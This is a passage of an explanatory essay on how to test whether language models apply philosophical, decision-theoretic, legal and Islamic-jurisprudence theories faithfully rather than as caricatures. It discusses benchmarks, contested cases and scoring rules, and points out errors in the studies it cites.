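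| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| QwQ 32B preview | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only QwQ, a model trained to reason at length before answering, earned a mark for reflection.

Qwen was the small model that credited Nozick with the difference principle. Llama 3.1 similarly credited him with the maximin principle, which political philosophers associate with Rawls because it makes the worst position as good as possible. When answering for Rawls, both models also misread the scenario by treating having few angles as a disadvantage. The larger Llama made a subtler mistake about Nozick. It correctly mentioned the Lockean proviso, his limit on taking unowned things when that leaves others worse off, but interpreted it as requiring the council's decisions to benefit every shape.

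Other replies were generic. Claude's proposals for Rawls were broadly egalitarian but not specifically Rawlsian, and its answer lost the application mark. The grading notes describe the larger Llama's replies as very generic, with limited relation to either theory, yet that model received full marks for applying Rawls. It isn't clear what standard would produce both judgements.

Gemma 2 27B recalled Nozick's theory poorly but then applied it correctly. Asghari and Biały suggest that smaller models may have less room to memorise texts but can still learn a concept well enough to generalise it. However, a model that knew only Nozick's reputation could also have passed, because the prompt doesn't mention force or fraud, and without them Nozick's theory and its caricature both recommend leaving the shapes alone. If the prompt had said that the triangles' ancestors seized the council by force,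 the theory and the caricature would have led to different recommendations.

The scenario also lacks a clear expected answer. Nozick's theory concerns holdings, and neither a seat on a council nor an angle is obviously a holding. QwQ wrote that it was "a bit stuck" on this point, but its final answer still required that the "initial acquisition of angle counts" be just, although nobody in the story acquires angles. Applying Rawls's theory, it suggested that the council could favour triangles if its policies helped shapes with more angles. But Rawls ranks fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle, so a specialist might ask who can join the council before asking whom it helps.

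Asghari and Biały marked the replies against their own understanding of the theories, so nobody can tell how often other specialists would have given the same marks. Their table contains only 14 pairs of model and philosopher, all based on one scenario. They also admit that style may have influenced them, since a conversational reply can seem more thoughtful than a list of bullet points. QwQ's replies included its "wait a minute" passages, and the prompt never asked any model to reflect. The study shows that one 2024 model could produce an impressive answer to an unfamiliar question, but not how reliably that model, or any other, would do so.

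### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory provides cases where rival theories disagree and each theory's expected answer can be calculated. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969. In the version given by *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), an agent always receives box 1 and can choose to take box 2 as well, which contains a small sum. A highly accurate predictor has already put a large sum in box 1 if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave box 2 behind.

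Under evidential decision theory, an agent should treat each choice as evidence about the world and pick the one with the best expected result. If the sums are $1,000 and $1,000,000 and the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who leaves box 2 can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while one who takes it can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. By this theory, the agent should therefore leave box 2.

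Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count. The $1,000,000 is already in box 1 or it isn't, and the agent's choice can't change that. If *p* is the probability that it is there, taking only box 1 is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. Philosophers largely agree about what each theory recommends here, so the case can have an answer key even though they still disagree about which theory is right.

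A model can learn the slogan "causal decision theorists take both boxes" without learning the theory. Small changes to the story expose this:

| Version | Evidential theory | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor is right 99% of the time | Leave box 2 | Take both |
| The predictor is right half the time | Take both | Take both |
| A guard watches the choice, then fills box 1 only if the agent left box 2 | Leave box 2 | Leave box 2 |

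The two theories disagree only in the 99% version. The other two versions test whether a model applies each theory or just its slogan. When the predictor is right half the time, the choice gives no evidence about what is in box 1, so the evidential theorist takes the extra $1,000. In the version with the guard, the choice causes the million to appear, so the causal theorist leaves the $1,000.

The case with the guard can also reveal a caricature of causal decision theory. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for making a model favour taking both boxes, which describe someone who wants immediate, guaranteed rewards and is sceptical of predictive systems. The instructions were meant to produce a tendency, not to explain a theory, but they are close to how an unsympathetic critic might describe causal decision theory. A causal decision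 theorist can trust the predictor completely and have no special preference for guaranteed money. Someone who took both boxes for the reasons in the instructions would probably also take both in front of the guard and lose the million.

### Judges who disagree about the same case

Courts routinely produce cases on which judges disagree, with the majority and the dissent answering the same question in opposite ways. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 110 such cases at the US Supreme Court. Each case appears twice, once for the justice who wrote the majority opinion and once for the justice who wrote the dissent. The model receives the facts, the legal question and a profile of the justice, but not the justice's name. The profile is a set of 14 numbers from −1 to +1, calculated from earlier opinions, that place the justice on contrasts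 such as textualism (following a law's wording) versus purposivism (following its aims).

The pairing solves the 80-out-of-100 problem because a model that ignores the profile gives the same answer both times, gets exactly one right and scores 50%. Without profiles, the ten models sided with the majority 90.88% of the time. Always giving the more common answer, yes or no, would have matched the majority in only 57.27% of cases. The court had published every decision by June 2025, before the companies released these models. The models had probably memorized many of the rulings.

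With profiles, average accuracy rose to 61.74%, and individual models ranged from 51.52% (GPT-5.6-Luna) to 71.21% (Gemini 3.7 Flash). The models averaged 82.94% accuracy for majority authors and 40.55% for dissenters. Even when the profile belonged to a dissenter, most answers followed the majority. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 got more than half of the dissents right.

Some of the gain may not come from legal philosophy. One of the 14 contrasts is between modern American conservatism and liberalism, although removing it reduced the gain only from about 12 points to 10. A model might also recognise a justice from the numbers and recall the vote. Zheng and colleagues suggest testing for this with unfamiliar cases and invented profiles. Even with these changes, the expected answer would be how a particular judge voted, so if a textualist misapplied textualism, a model that predicted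 the mistake would be marked correct.

*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026) tested whether four models could identify arguments from wording, system, history and purpose in rulings of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Recognising a school's arguments is a separate skill from predicting its verdicts, and a model could label every sentence correctly without being able to predict the verdict any school would reach.

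### Four schools of Islamic law

Sunni Islam has four major schools of jurisprudence (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), which recognise one another as valid and often reach different rulings on the same question. Reference works list the rulings by school, so evaluators can look up the expected answers instead of deriving them.

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) took 120 questions from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia and recorded each school's answer in Arabic and English. One question concerns the funeral prayer for someone whose body is absent. The Prophet once offered such a prayer for a man named Najashi. The Hanafi and Maliki schools hold that this was a privilege of the Prophet and that the prayer is not prescribed for others. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that it is prescribed, because anyone who claims a special privilege has to provide evidence for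 it. An answer key like this gives reasons as well as rulings. One divergent case is not enough, though, because a model that confused the Hanafi school with the Maliki would still get this question right.

GPT-4o did best in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct. It scored 56% for the Hanafi school and only 37% for the Maliki, perhaps because more Hanafi material is available online. In Arabic it scored 28%. These scores combine questions on which the schools agree with questions on which they differ, so they don't show how often the model told the schools apart. Atif and colleagues also point out that differences in terminology can cause errors in such a table. In the Hanafi school *wajib* has a distinct technical meaning, while other schools use it as a synonym for *fard*, or obligatory. Whether two schools use the same word therefore doesn't show whether they agree.

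*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) includes 820 multiple-choice questions that name a school of Islamic jurisprudence and take their wrong options from rival schools or from plausible variations, so a wrong answer can show which schools a model has confused. For example, the Shafi'i school treats congregational prayer as a duty of the community, the Hanbali school as a duty of each individual, and the Maliki school as recommended. A model that answers "recommended" for the Shafi'i school has given the Maliki position. *IslamicMMLU* reports that models did confuse schools in this way, but not how often. On all 3,200 jurisprudence questions that have a correct answer, the 26 models scored between 45.2% (GPT-3.5-turbo) and 89.1% (Gemini 3 Flash).

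Another 800 questions name no school and offer one correct ruling from each of the four, so the answers directly fill in the generic column. Gemini 3 Flash chose the four schools almost equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time. The paper states that only Claude Opus 4.5 departed significantly from an even split after correction for multiple tests, with a chi-squared statistic of 16.06. That cannot be right if GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, because a 35.6% share would give a statistic of at least 48.

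Some of these questions also have fewer than four distinct answers. One asks about a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. The marriage is valid in the Hanafi option and invalid in the other three, which differ only slightly in wording. A model that answers "invalid" can choose among those three only by their wording, so its choice reveals little about which of the three schools it favours.

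Language models extracted the rulings in the answer key from a single encyclopedia. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo checked 213 questions and approved 207. Two of the three he rejected outright attributed a ruling to the wrong school, which is the error the test is supposed to detect.

A large benchmark may still contain very few cases on which rival theories disagree. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covers seven schools with 718 items, but only five ask for a comparison across schools. On those five, GPT-5 scored 20% without worked examples in the prompt and 60% with them, a difference of two answers. Even the sample item for this category contrasts Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf, who belonged to the same school.

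### Famous cases and remembered verdicts

The clearest divergent cases are often the most famous, and the standard verdicts on them appear many times in models' training data. Elmahjub and colleagues tried to limit this exposure by favouring legal texts rarely discussed online and by keeping 80% of their items unpublished. An evaluator who wants to use a famous case can disguise it, alter it, or both.

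*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known puzzle about 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, and proving it takes some ingenuity. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle becomes trivial, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Models that solved the original puzzles often failed easy versions like this one.

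The researchers then moved the easy puzzles to new settings, turning the chameleons into football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. Every model did better on the disguised easy puzzles than on the undisguised ones, so at least some of the failures came from remembering the original rather than an inability to do the reasoning. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) also found models confidently repeating memorised solutions to altered logic puzzles.

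The problem persisted in models from early 2026. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave nine models 30 riddles and 30 near-copies without the trick. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the copies right, while people got 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the copies right. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to solve its copy. Extended reasoning might have helped, but all nine models ran without it. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro got most of the copies right.

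Studies of moral judgement have started to use similar variations. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) compares a prompt that begins "You know the Trolley Problem" with one that describes the runaway trolley without naming the problem, because the name may trigger a trained response. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) replaces the trolley with an aeroplane that is about to crash. Rewriting a scenario can accidentally change a detail that matters to the theory, such as whether the person deciding is a bystander or the driver, so specialists should confirm that the expected answer has not changed.

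Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain example would be easy to alter in this way. If the fans had stolen the money they paid, the theory would no longer support Chamberlain's claim to it, and a model that still said he could keep it would have failed. Retelling the altered story about a singer at a concert would help to explain the failure. If the model answers correctly about the singer, it was probably repeating a memorized verdict on Chamberlain. If it says the singer can keep the stolen money too, it is more likely to be applying the caricature.

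## Scoring cases on which a theory's own experts disagree

If an answer key lists only one answer for a contested case, such as the stolen farm, a model can lose credit for reaching a conclusion that a competent specialist defends. The simplest remedy is to drop such cases, as Pichler and Pagel did when they kept only the sentences on which they agreed.

Dropping contested cases makes scoring easy, but it removes the cases where expertise shows. Someone who has read one encyclopedia entry on Nozick and someone who has taught his work for twenty years will agree about the stolen tractor. They are more likely to differ about the farm, because the specialist knows how others have tried to fill the gap Nozick left on rectification. A test without such cases can give both people the same score, and it can't detect a model that presents a disputed reading as settled.

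### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem is a well-studied contested case in decision theory. Suppose you are convinced that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. You slightly prefer to smoke, and you strongly prefer not to get cancer. Under causal decision theory, you should smoke, because smoking cannot give you the gene. Specialists disagree about what evidential decision theory implies.

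On the textbook reading, evidential decision theory forbids smoking in the smoking lesion case. Suppose half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers carry a gene, and that every carrier gets cancer and nobody else does. If smoking has a value of 1 and cancer a value of −100, smoking has an expected value of 1 − 50 = −49, and refraining has −10. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gives this verdict without qualification, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry treats similar medical cases the same way. Critics use the case against the theory because almost everyone thinks the advice is wrong.

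Defenders reply with the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells set out in 1982. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving (the tickle), and people can tell whether they have one. Suppose that, whether or not they smoke, 60% of people with the craving carry the gene and 5% of people without the craving do. These figures fit the earlier ones if nine in eleven smokers have the craving and one in eleven non-smokers does. Smoking is then worth −59 and refraining −60 for someone with the craving, and −4 and −5 for someone without it. Smoking is worth 1 more in both cases, so evidential decision theory permits it.

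In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) attributes the two verdicts to two versions of evidential decision theory. The naive version uses the raw correlation and forbids smoking. The sophisticated version holds fixed whatever produces the correlation, such as the gene or the craving, and permits smoking. Vassend concedes this even though he argues for causal decision theory on other grounds.

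The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz examines the defence's two assumptions in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. One is that the gene works through a desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, replies that the agent is then really choosing whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this reply.

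Schwarz is more worried by the assumption that agents know their own desires. Evidential decision theory tells agents to choose what is best given their desires, which they can do without knowing what those desires are. In his version of the case, carriers of a gene have an overwhelming desire to smoke, and the agent doesn't know whether she is a carrier. Schwarz concludes that the theory forbids her to smoke, though he is not fully convinced that the story is coherent. According to a passage quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), Eells had limited his claim to agents who know their own desires.

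A faithful answer to the smoking lesion problem explains that evidential decision theory forbids smoking based on the raw correlation between smoking and cancer, but permits it if the agent can detect the craving to smoke. It also reports that experts disagree about whether a rational agent must be able to detect that craving.

An evaluator can settle part of the dispute by writing the disputed assumption into the prompt. If the gene acts only through a craving and the agent knows she has the craving, both Eells and Schwarz should say that the theory permits smoking. Stipulating that she doesn't know about the craving would settle less, because Ahmed argues that she would discover it by deliberating anyway.

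The version of Newcomb's problem in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) avoids this dispute by stipulating that nothing the agent knows, including that she is inclined towards one box, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. Even so, Neal argues that causal decision theory recommends taking one box if the predictor works by simulating the agent's thoughts, since she can't tell whether she is the simulation. Arguments like this can make a settled case contested, so a list of contested cases should give the date it was compiled.

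### A 60–40 split

An evaluator who keeps the contested cases can compare the model's answers with the distribution of expert answers, require the model to say that the point is contested, or give credit for any position that a recognised camp defends. The same model can score very differently under these rules.

Suppose 100 specialists consider a version of the smoking case, and 60 say evidential decision theory permits smoking while 40 say it forbids it. An evaluator asks a model the same question 100 times, and the model answers "permits" every time without mentioning that specialists disagree.

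The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. Here it is ½ × (|1.00 − 0.60| + |0 − 0.40|) = 0.40, where 0 would be a perfect match. The score in the table is 1 minus this distance, and the table includes two other models for comparison.

| Scoring rule | Always "permits" | Tosses a coin | Reports the 60–40 split and its reason |
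|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer is the only correct one | 100% | 50% | No single answer to mark |
| Match the distribution | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Say that the point is contested | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Any recognised camp's verdict | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the distribution rule, a coin toss scores higher than a model that always gives the majority view. Any one of the specialists would also score poorly, at 60% or 40%, because each holds a single view. The rule is better for testing whether a model can predict what specialists would say than whether it can work out what the theory implies. It also needs a large panel. If six of ten specialists say "permits", the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 31% to 83%, so ten specialists are enough to show that both views exist but not how common each is.

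Repeating the question is also a poor way to find out what distribution a model would predict, so an evaluator who wants the distribution should ask for it directly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose one option 70% of the time and the other 30%. It chose the first in all 200 replies, but gave the correct shares when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply. They then tried 100 opinion-survey questions without supplying the real distributions. Asking for the distribution directly gave an average distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for pooling the answers of simulated respondents.

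A model can satisfy the second rule, which requires it to report a dispute, by saying "scholars disagree" about every case. Including settled cases in the test penalizes this. If 20 of 100 cases are contested and the model calls all 100 contested, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.20, which gives an F1 of 0.33. The model should also have to say what the dispute is about, because a remark that views differ would fit any theory.

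The third rule gives credit for any camp's position. When a yes-or-no question has a camp on each side, either verdict passes, so only the reasons can distinguish good answers from bad ones. For example, an answer might say that evidential decision theory permits smoking because the agent's craving already gives her the evidence that smoking would. That is Eells's position, so it earns credit. An answer that says the theory permits smoking because smoking can't cause the gene reaches the same verdict but gives causal decision theory's reason, so it should earn nothing.

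The best combination for most purposes is probably to require the model to report the dispute and to accept any recognised camp's verdict if the model also gives that camp's reason. Contested cases should also be scored separately. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses a set of Newcomb-like questions tagged "attitude" or "capability", apparently to separate matters of opinion from questions with a right answer. Such tags need checking. In one item, a gene causes both heart attacks and late waking, and the question is whether late waking causes heart attacks. The item is tagged "attitude", although the natural answer is no.

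### Expert agreement as a ceiling

A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, without understanding the theory better than any of them, so the rate of agreement among experts is not the highest score a model could reach. When specialists split 60–40 on a case, two picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random specialist 60% of the time.

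For the legal-philosophy benchmark from Zheng and colleagues, three law-trained annotators placed each of 220 Supreme Court opinions on the benchmark's 14 contrasts, with "hard to say" as a third option. The researchers kept all three sets of labels instead of reducing them to one. Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of labels, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.474. Agreement was about 51% on whether an opinion favoured formal or substantive equality, and between 76% and 81% on the five clearest contrasts.

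Models agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, which was 69% of the time. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that models can understand legal philosophy as law-trained people do. But a model can match all three annotators when they are unanimous, two when they split two to one, and one when all three differ. The best possible score is therefore between 79% and 85%, depending on how often all three differed, which is at least ten points above the human rate.

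Every model answered "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three differed. This suggests that models can detect some of the ambiguity that people find. They may also hedge too much, because for most models the most common mismatch was answering "hard to say" when an annotator had chosen a side. When GPT-5.6-Sol and the two Claude models didn't match an annotator, they more often chose the opposite side.

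A split among annotators doesn't prove that a case is contested, since one of them may have misread the opinion. Asking annotators for their reasons also helps here, because each side of a real dispute should have a defensible reason.

### Physicists, philosophers and their machine personas

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) tried to reproduce a whole population of experts, including their disagreements about scientific realism. Scientific realism is the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. Its main rival in the study is instrumentalism, which treats theories as tools for prediction.

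The researchers started from an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements from 0 ("This sounds completely wrong to me") to 100. One statement was "Electrons exist", and another was that the unobservable objects of physics are useful fictions. For each respondent, the researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo play a matching persona and rate the same statements. A physicist's persona included the person's field, years of research and type of work, while a philosopher's included the position that the philosopher had chosen in the debate. They used an old model because it was released before the survey was published and so could not have learned the results.

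The average answers of people and their personas were close, with a mean gap per statement of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Among physicists, the gap was smallest for "Electrons exist" (0.3 points) and largest for a statement that general relativity is a predictive tool and doesn't reveal an underlying order of nature (24.6). The physicists' gap was 8.6 points with GPT-4, 8.5 with GPT-5-nano, and 7.2 on a different realism survey. Individual people could still differ considerably from their own personas.

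The models were less realist than the people, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.6 for philosophers. They reproduced the physicists' stronger realism, but the gap between the two professions was 2.3 points among the models and 4.3 among the people. The models' answers also varied less, with standard deviations lower by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. People's ratings of a statement tended to spread across the whole scale or cluster at one end, while the models' ratings formed a bell curve.

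The machines were more coherent, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers. To calculate the coherence score, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera reverse a respondent's ratings of the instrumentalist statements, take the standard deviation of those and the realist ratings together, and subtract it from 50, the largest possible standard deviation. They suggest, provocatively, that machines may be better philosophers than people.

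The formula doesn't support that reading, because indecisive answers score high. A respondent who answers 50 to everything has a standard deviation of 0 and gets the maximum score of 50. A committed realist whose answers, after the reversal, are 95 on 20 of the 22 statements and 20 on the other two gets 28. The machines' weaker realism and narrower spread are what one would expect if some of their extra coherence came from answering near the middle of the scale.

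Caricature could also raise the score. Some philosophers believe in electrons but doubt that the best theories are true. This position, called entity realism, is consistent, but the formula scores it as incoherent. A persona that left out the doubt would look more coherent and would misrepresent the philosopher. Alternatively, the model's answers may simply contain less noise. Survey respondents were told to follow their immediate inclination, while the model wrote all 30 numbers in one reply and could make each consistent with the earlier ones.

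Caricature seems the least likely of these to be the main cause. If the personas had exaggerated realist views, they would have been more realist than the people they imitated, but they were less realist. Exaggerated realists and instrumentalists could cancel out in the average, but their answers would be more spread out than people's, and the personas' answers were less spread out. Researchers could separate noise from caricature by giving the same people the survey twice, since differences between their two sets of answers would be mostly noise. If the personas are still more coherent than the stable part of people's answers, and their closeness to the middle doesn't explain it, they have probably lost some of the qualifications in people's real views.

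### Simulated philosophers

The 2020 PhilPapers survey covers far more of philosophy, recording the views of 1,785 philosophers on 100 questions. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) simulated 277 philosophers with public profiles. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each philosopher's institution, doctorate, specialisms and interests, then asked for that philosopher's answers.

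The models lost much of the variety in philosophers' views. With answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance within a question was 0.062 for the philosophers, 1.4 to 2.4 times the models' 0.026 to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the philosophers' variance, but on ten questions it gave the same answer for every philosopher. The models' errors were smallest on whether other minds exist, where philosophers nearly all agree, and largest on immortality and the arguments for God's existence. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on philosophers' survey answers brought the correlations between its answers closer to those in the philosophers' answers, but reduced its variance from 0.042 to 0.028.

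Even a good forecaster would lose some variety, because a profile doesn't include a philosopher's beliefs. If 60% of epistemologists hold a view, the best guess for each one is that they hold it, so the simulated epistemologists all agree. Shi and Haupt also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to zero. Raising it might not add much variety. When Jang and colleagues gave survey questions to GPT-4o personas, repeating each persona-question pair 50 times at a temperature of 1, 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time.

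The stereotypes that the models applied to specialists are harder to explain as best guesses. In the 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. Across the seven models, the average difference was 69 points. This fits Perkins's definition of caricature because it exaggerates a real difference, although a best guess can also turn a moderate difference into a large one. The survey found no significant link between specialising in the philosophy of biology and favouring the "biological view" of personal identity, but in GPT-5.1's answers the correlation was 0.93. The shared word "biology" is the most likely explanation. The models did get one strong pattern right, that most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists.

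The 277 philosophers left 81% of the answers blank, and some specialisms had fewer than five members, so the comparisons above use the full survey. The loss of variety nevertheless appeared in all seven models. Evaluators therefore can't rely on simulated specialists to label test cases, because a 60–40 split could become unanimous in the simulation, and the evaluators would then record a contested case as settled in the answer key.

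## Having experts judge the model's answers

Specialists can judge a model's answers in two ways. They can see the answers mixed with the theorist's own and try to pick out the real ones, which tests whether the model's answers sound like the theorist. They can also check each answer against a rubric, item by item. This can test whether the answer follows from the theory, but only if the rubric includes that as a criterion.

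### Picking out the real Dennett

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, used the first design. In March 2022 they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 further training on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on minds and free will. They then put the same ten questions to Dennett and to the model, which they called DigiDan. They kept four of DigiDan's answers to each question and asked 25 experts on Dennett's work to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

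The experts were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had predicted 80%. If the experts guessed whenever they didn't recognise the real answer, they recognised it about 39% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.20 = 0.51). A score of 80% would have meant recognising it 75% of the time.

GPT-3 is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but the controls are still worth copying. The researchers discarded machine answers that were more than five words shorter than Dennett's, and they replaced curly quotation marks, which might have given the source away. They did not select answers for quality. Because of the length requirement, they needed 16 and 22 attempts to get four usable replies for two of Dennett's longer answers.

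Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. This is a reason to doubt the design, because a task probably doesn't test much specialist knowledge if specialists do little better on it than interested readers. Ordinary research participants, who had to tell the machine's answers from those of an "actual human philosopher", did little better than chance.

### When the theorist departs from the theory

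One of the ten questions asked whether people could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Eleven of the 25 experts chose an answer by DigiDan stating that some robots already have beliefs. Only five chose Dennett's real answer, which was that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents.

*DigiDan's "Mistake"* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that the experts had good reason to choose as they did. For most of his career, Dennett held that to have beliefs is to be something whose behaviour others can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming it acts rationally. He explicitly included chess machines. He became much more sceptical about AI late in his life, but those writings are a small part of his work. DigiDan's answer therefore arguably fit Dennett's writings as a whole better than Dennett's own answer did.

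This matters for scoring because an identification test counts only the answer the theorist wrote that day as correct. On the robot question, experts were marked wrong for correctly applying the theory that made Dennett famous. DigiDan was right about what Dennett's theory of belief implies, though it misrepresented what he thought in his last years. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested giving recent writings more weight in training. Schwitzgebel agreed that this should be possible but warned that relying on too few texts could produce strange or unstable results.

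Schwitzgebel also reports an argument by his student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of Schwitzgebel himself. A replica that only quotes its source is perfectly faithful but can't answer a new question, while one that differs too much from the source becomes random or generic. Applying a theory to a new case requires going somewhat beyond the original texts, so closeness to them can't be the only standard.

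A model's ability to pass as a theorist would be weak evidence that it applies the theory soundly, even if theorists never changed their minds. Dennett's answers were 40 to 122 words long and the questions covered themes from across his work, so a model could do well by restating his positions without reasoning from them. Experts also recognize a theorist by his best-known features, so an expert looking for the most Dennett-like of five paragraphs might prefer a caricature to a carefully qualified answer.

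Failing the test proves little either. Schwitzgebel thinks that DigiDan captured the content of Dennett's views better than his wit, and some experts may have found the real answers by their prose. (Dennett ended his reply about robots by recommending the old-fashioned way of making one with beliefs, which is to have a baby.)

The participants also rated how closely each answer resembled what Dennett might say, which is closer to what an evaluator needs to know. It would be better still to ask whether an answer follows from a stated version of the theory, for the reasons the theory gives, and a rubric breaks that question into parts.

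### Rubrics for five moral theories

*MoReBench*, released in October 2025, applies the second design to moral reasoning. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote the project's rubrics. About two-thirds had doctorates, and the others had relevant professional experience. Most of their work went into the 23,018 criteria for 1,000 general dilemmas, and they had to write these criteria without relying on any moral theory.

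A separate part, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. The model receives a scenario, the theory's name and a one-paragraph definition, and must reason to a decision. The table gives average scores out of 100 for 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced.

| Theory | Thinking trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
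| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Bentham's act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

(On T. M. Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.)

*MoReBench* treats the first column as its main result. A thinking trace is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but developers of closed models often release only a generated summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces scored 27.8 on Gauthier's theory and 27.9 on Aristotle's, while its final answers scored 67.3 and 74.6. Most of that difference probably comes from what the summaries left out. In a later account of the project, the *MoReBench* developers warn that summarised reasoning can smooth over a messy and possibly illogical train of thought.

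To defend the use of reasoning traces, *MoReBench* reports an experiment in which researchers replaced three models' reasoning with an argument written by an expert. The models changed their decisions between 81% and 92% of the time when the argument favoured the opposite choice, and between 1% and 10% of the time when it favoured the choice they had already made. So models act on the reasoning placed before their answers, but this doesn't show that a summary of that reasoning is accurate. An evaluator who wants to know whether users are getting a faithful application should grade the final answer, because that is what users read.

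On final answers, virtue ethics moves slightly ahead of contractualism, and only Gauthier's theory remains clearly behind the rest. *MoReBench* suggests that models do better on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning because academic writing discusses those theories more, or as a side effect of training. The differences between theories are statistically significant, but each theory has its own scenarios and rubrics, and the significance test treats the 14 models as the sample. The result therefore suggests that other models would show a similar pattern on these scenarios, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen with 30 new scenarios for each theory.

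The definitions are another reason for caution. The definition of "Benthamite" utilitarianism allows well-being to mean happiness, satisfied preferences or fulfilled needs, whereas Bentham counted only pleasure and pain. The definition of Gauthier's theory describes a bargain between self-interested people but leaves out his rule for how much each of them should concede. The experts who wrote the rubrics worked from these definitions too, so a model can score well by applying the definition even if a Gauthier scholar might find the answer superficial.

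### What the scores mean

Each criterion in *MoReBench* has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A short rubric for Nozick and the stolen farm might look like this:

- **+3:** states that the theft brings the principle of rectification into play
- **+2:** states that Nozick never worked out what rectification requires
- **+1:** mentions that some libertarians think only the wrongdoer owes anything
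- **−3:** condemns the tax because whatever the market yields is just

With *p* for a criterion's weight and *r* for the grader's verdict on it, the printed formula is

score = Σ (sgn(*p*) × *r* × *p*) / Σ |*p*|

where sgn(*p*) is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one, and *r* is 1 or −1. *MoReBench* describes *r* as whether the answer fulfils the criterion, but the formula can't work that way. Multiplying a weight by its own sign always gives a positive number, so the minus sign on the last criterion disappears and committing the error raises the score. A perfect answer would get (3 + 2 + 1 − 3) / 9 = 1/3, and an answer that added the caricature to it would get 1.

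The formula makes sense if *r* = 1 means that the answer met a positive criterion or avoided a negative one. An answer that misses only the +2 criterion then scores (3 − 2 + 1 + 3) / 9 = 5/9.

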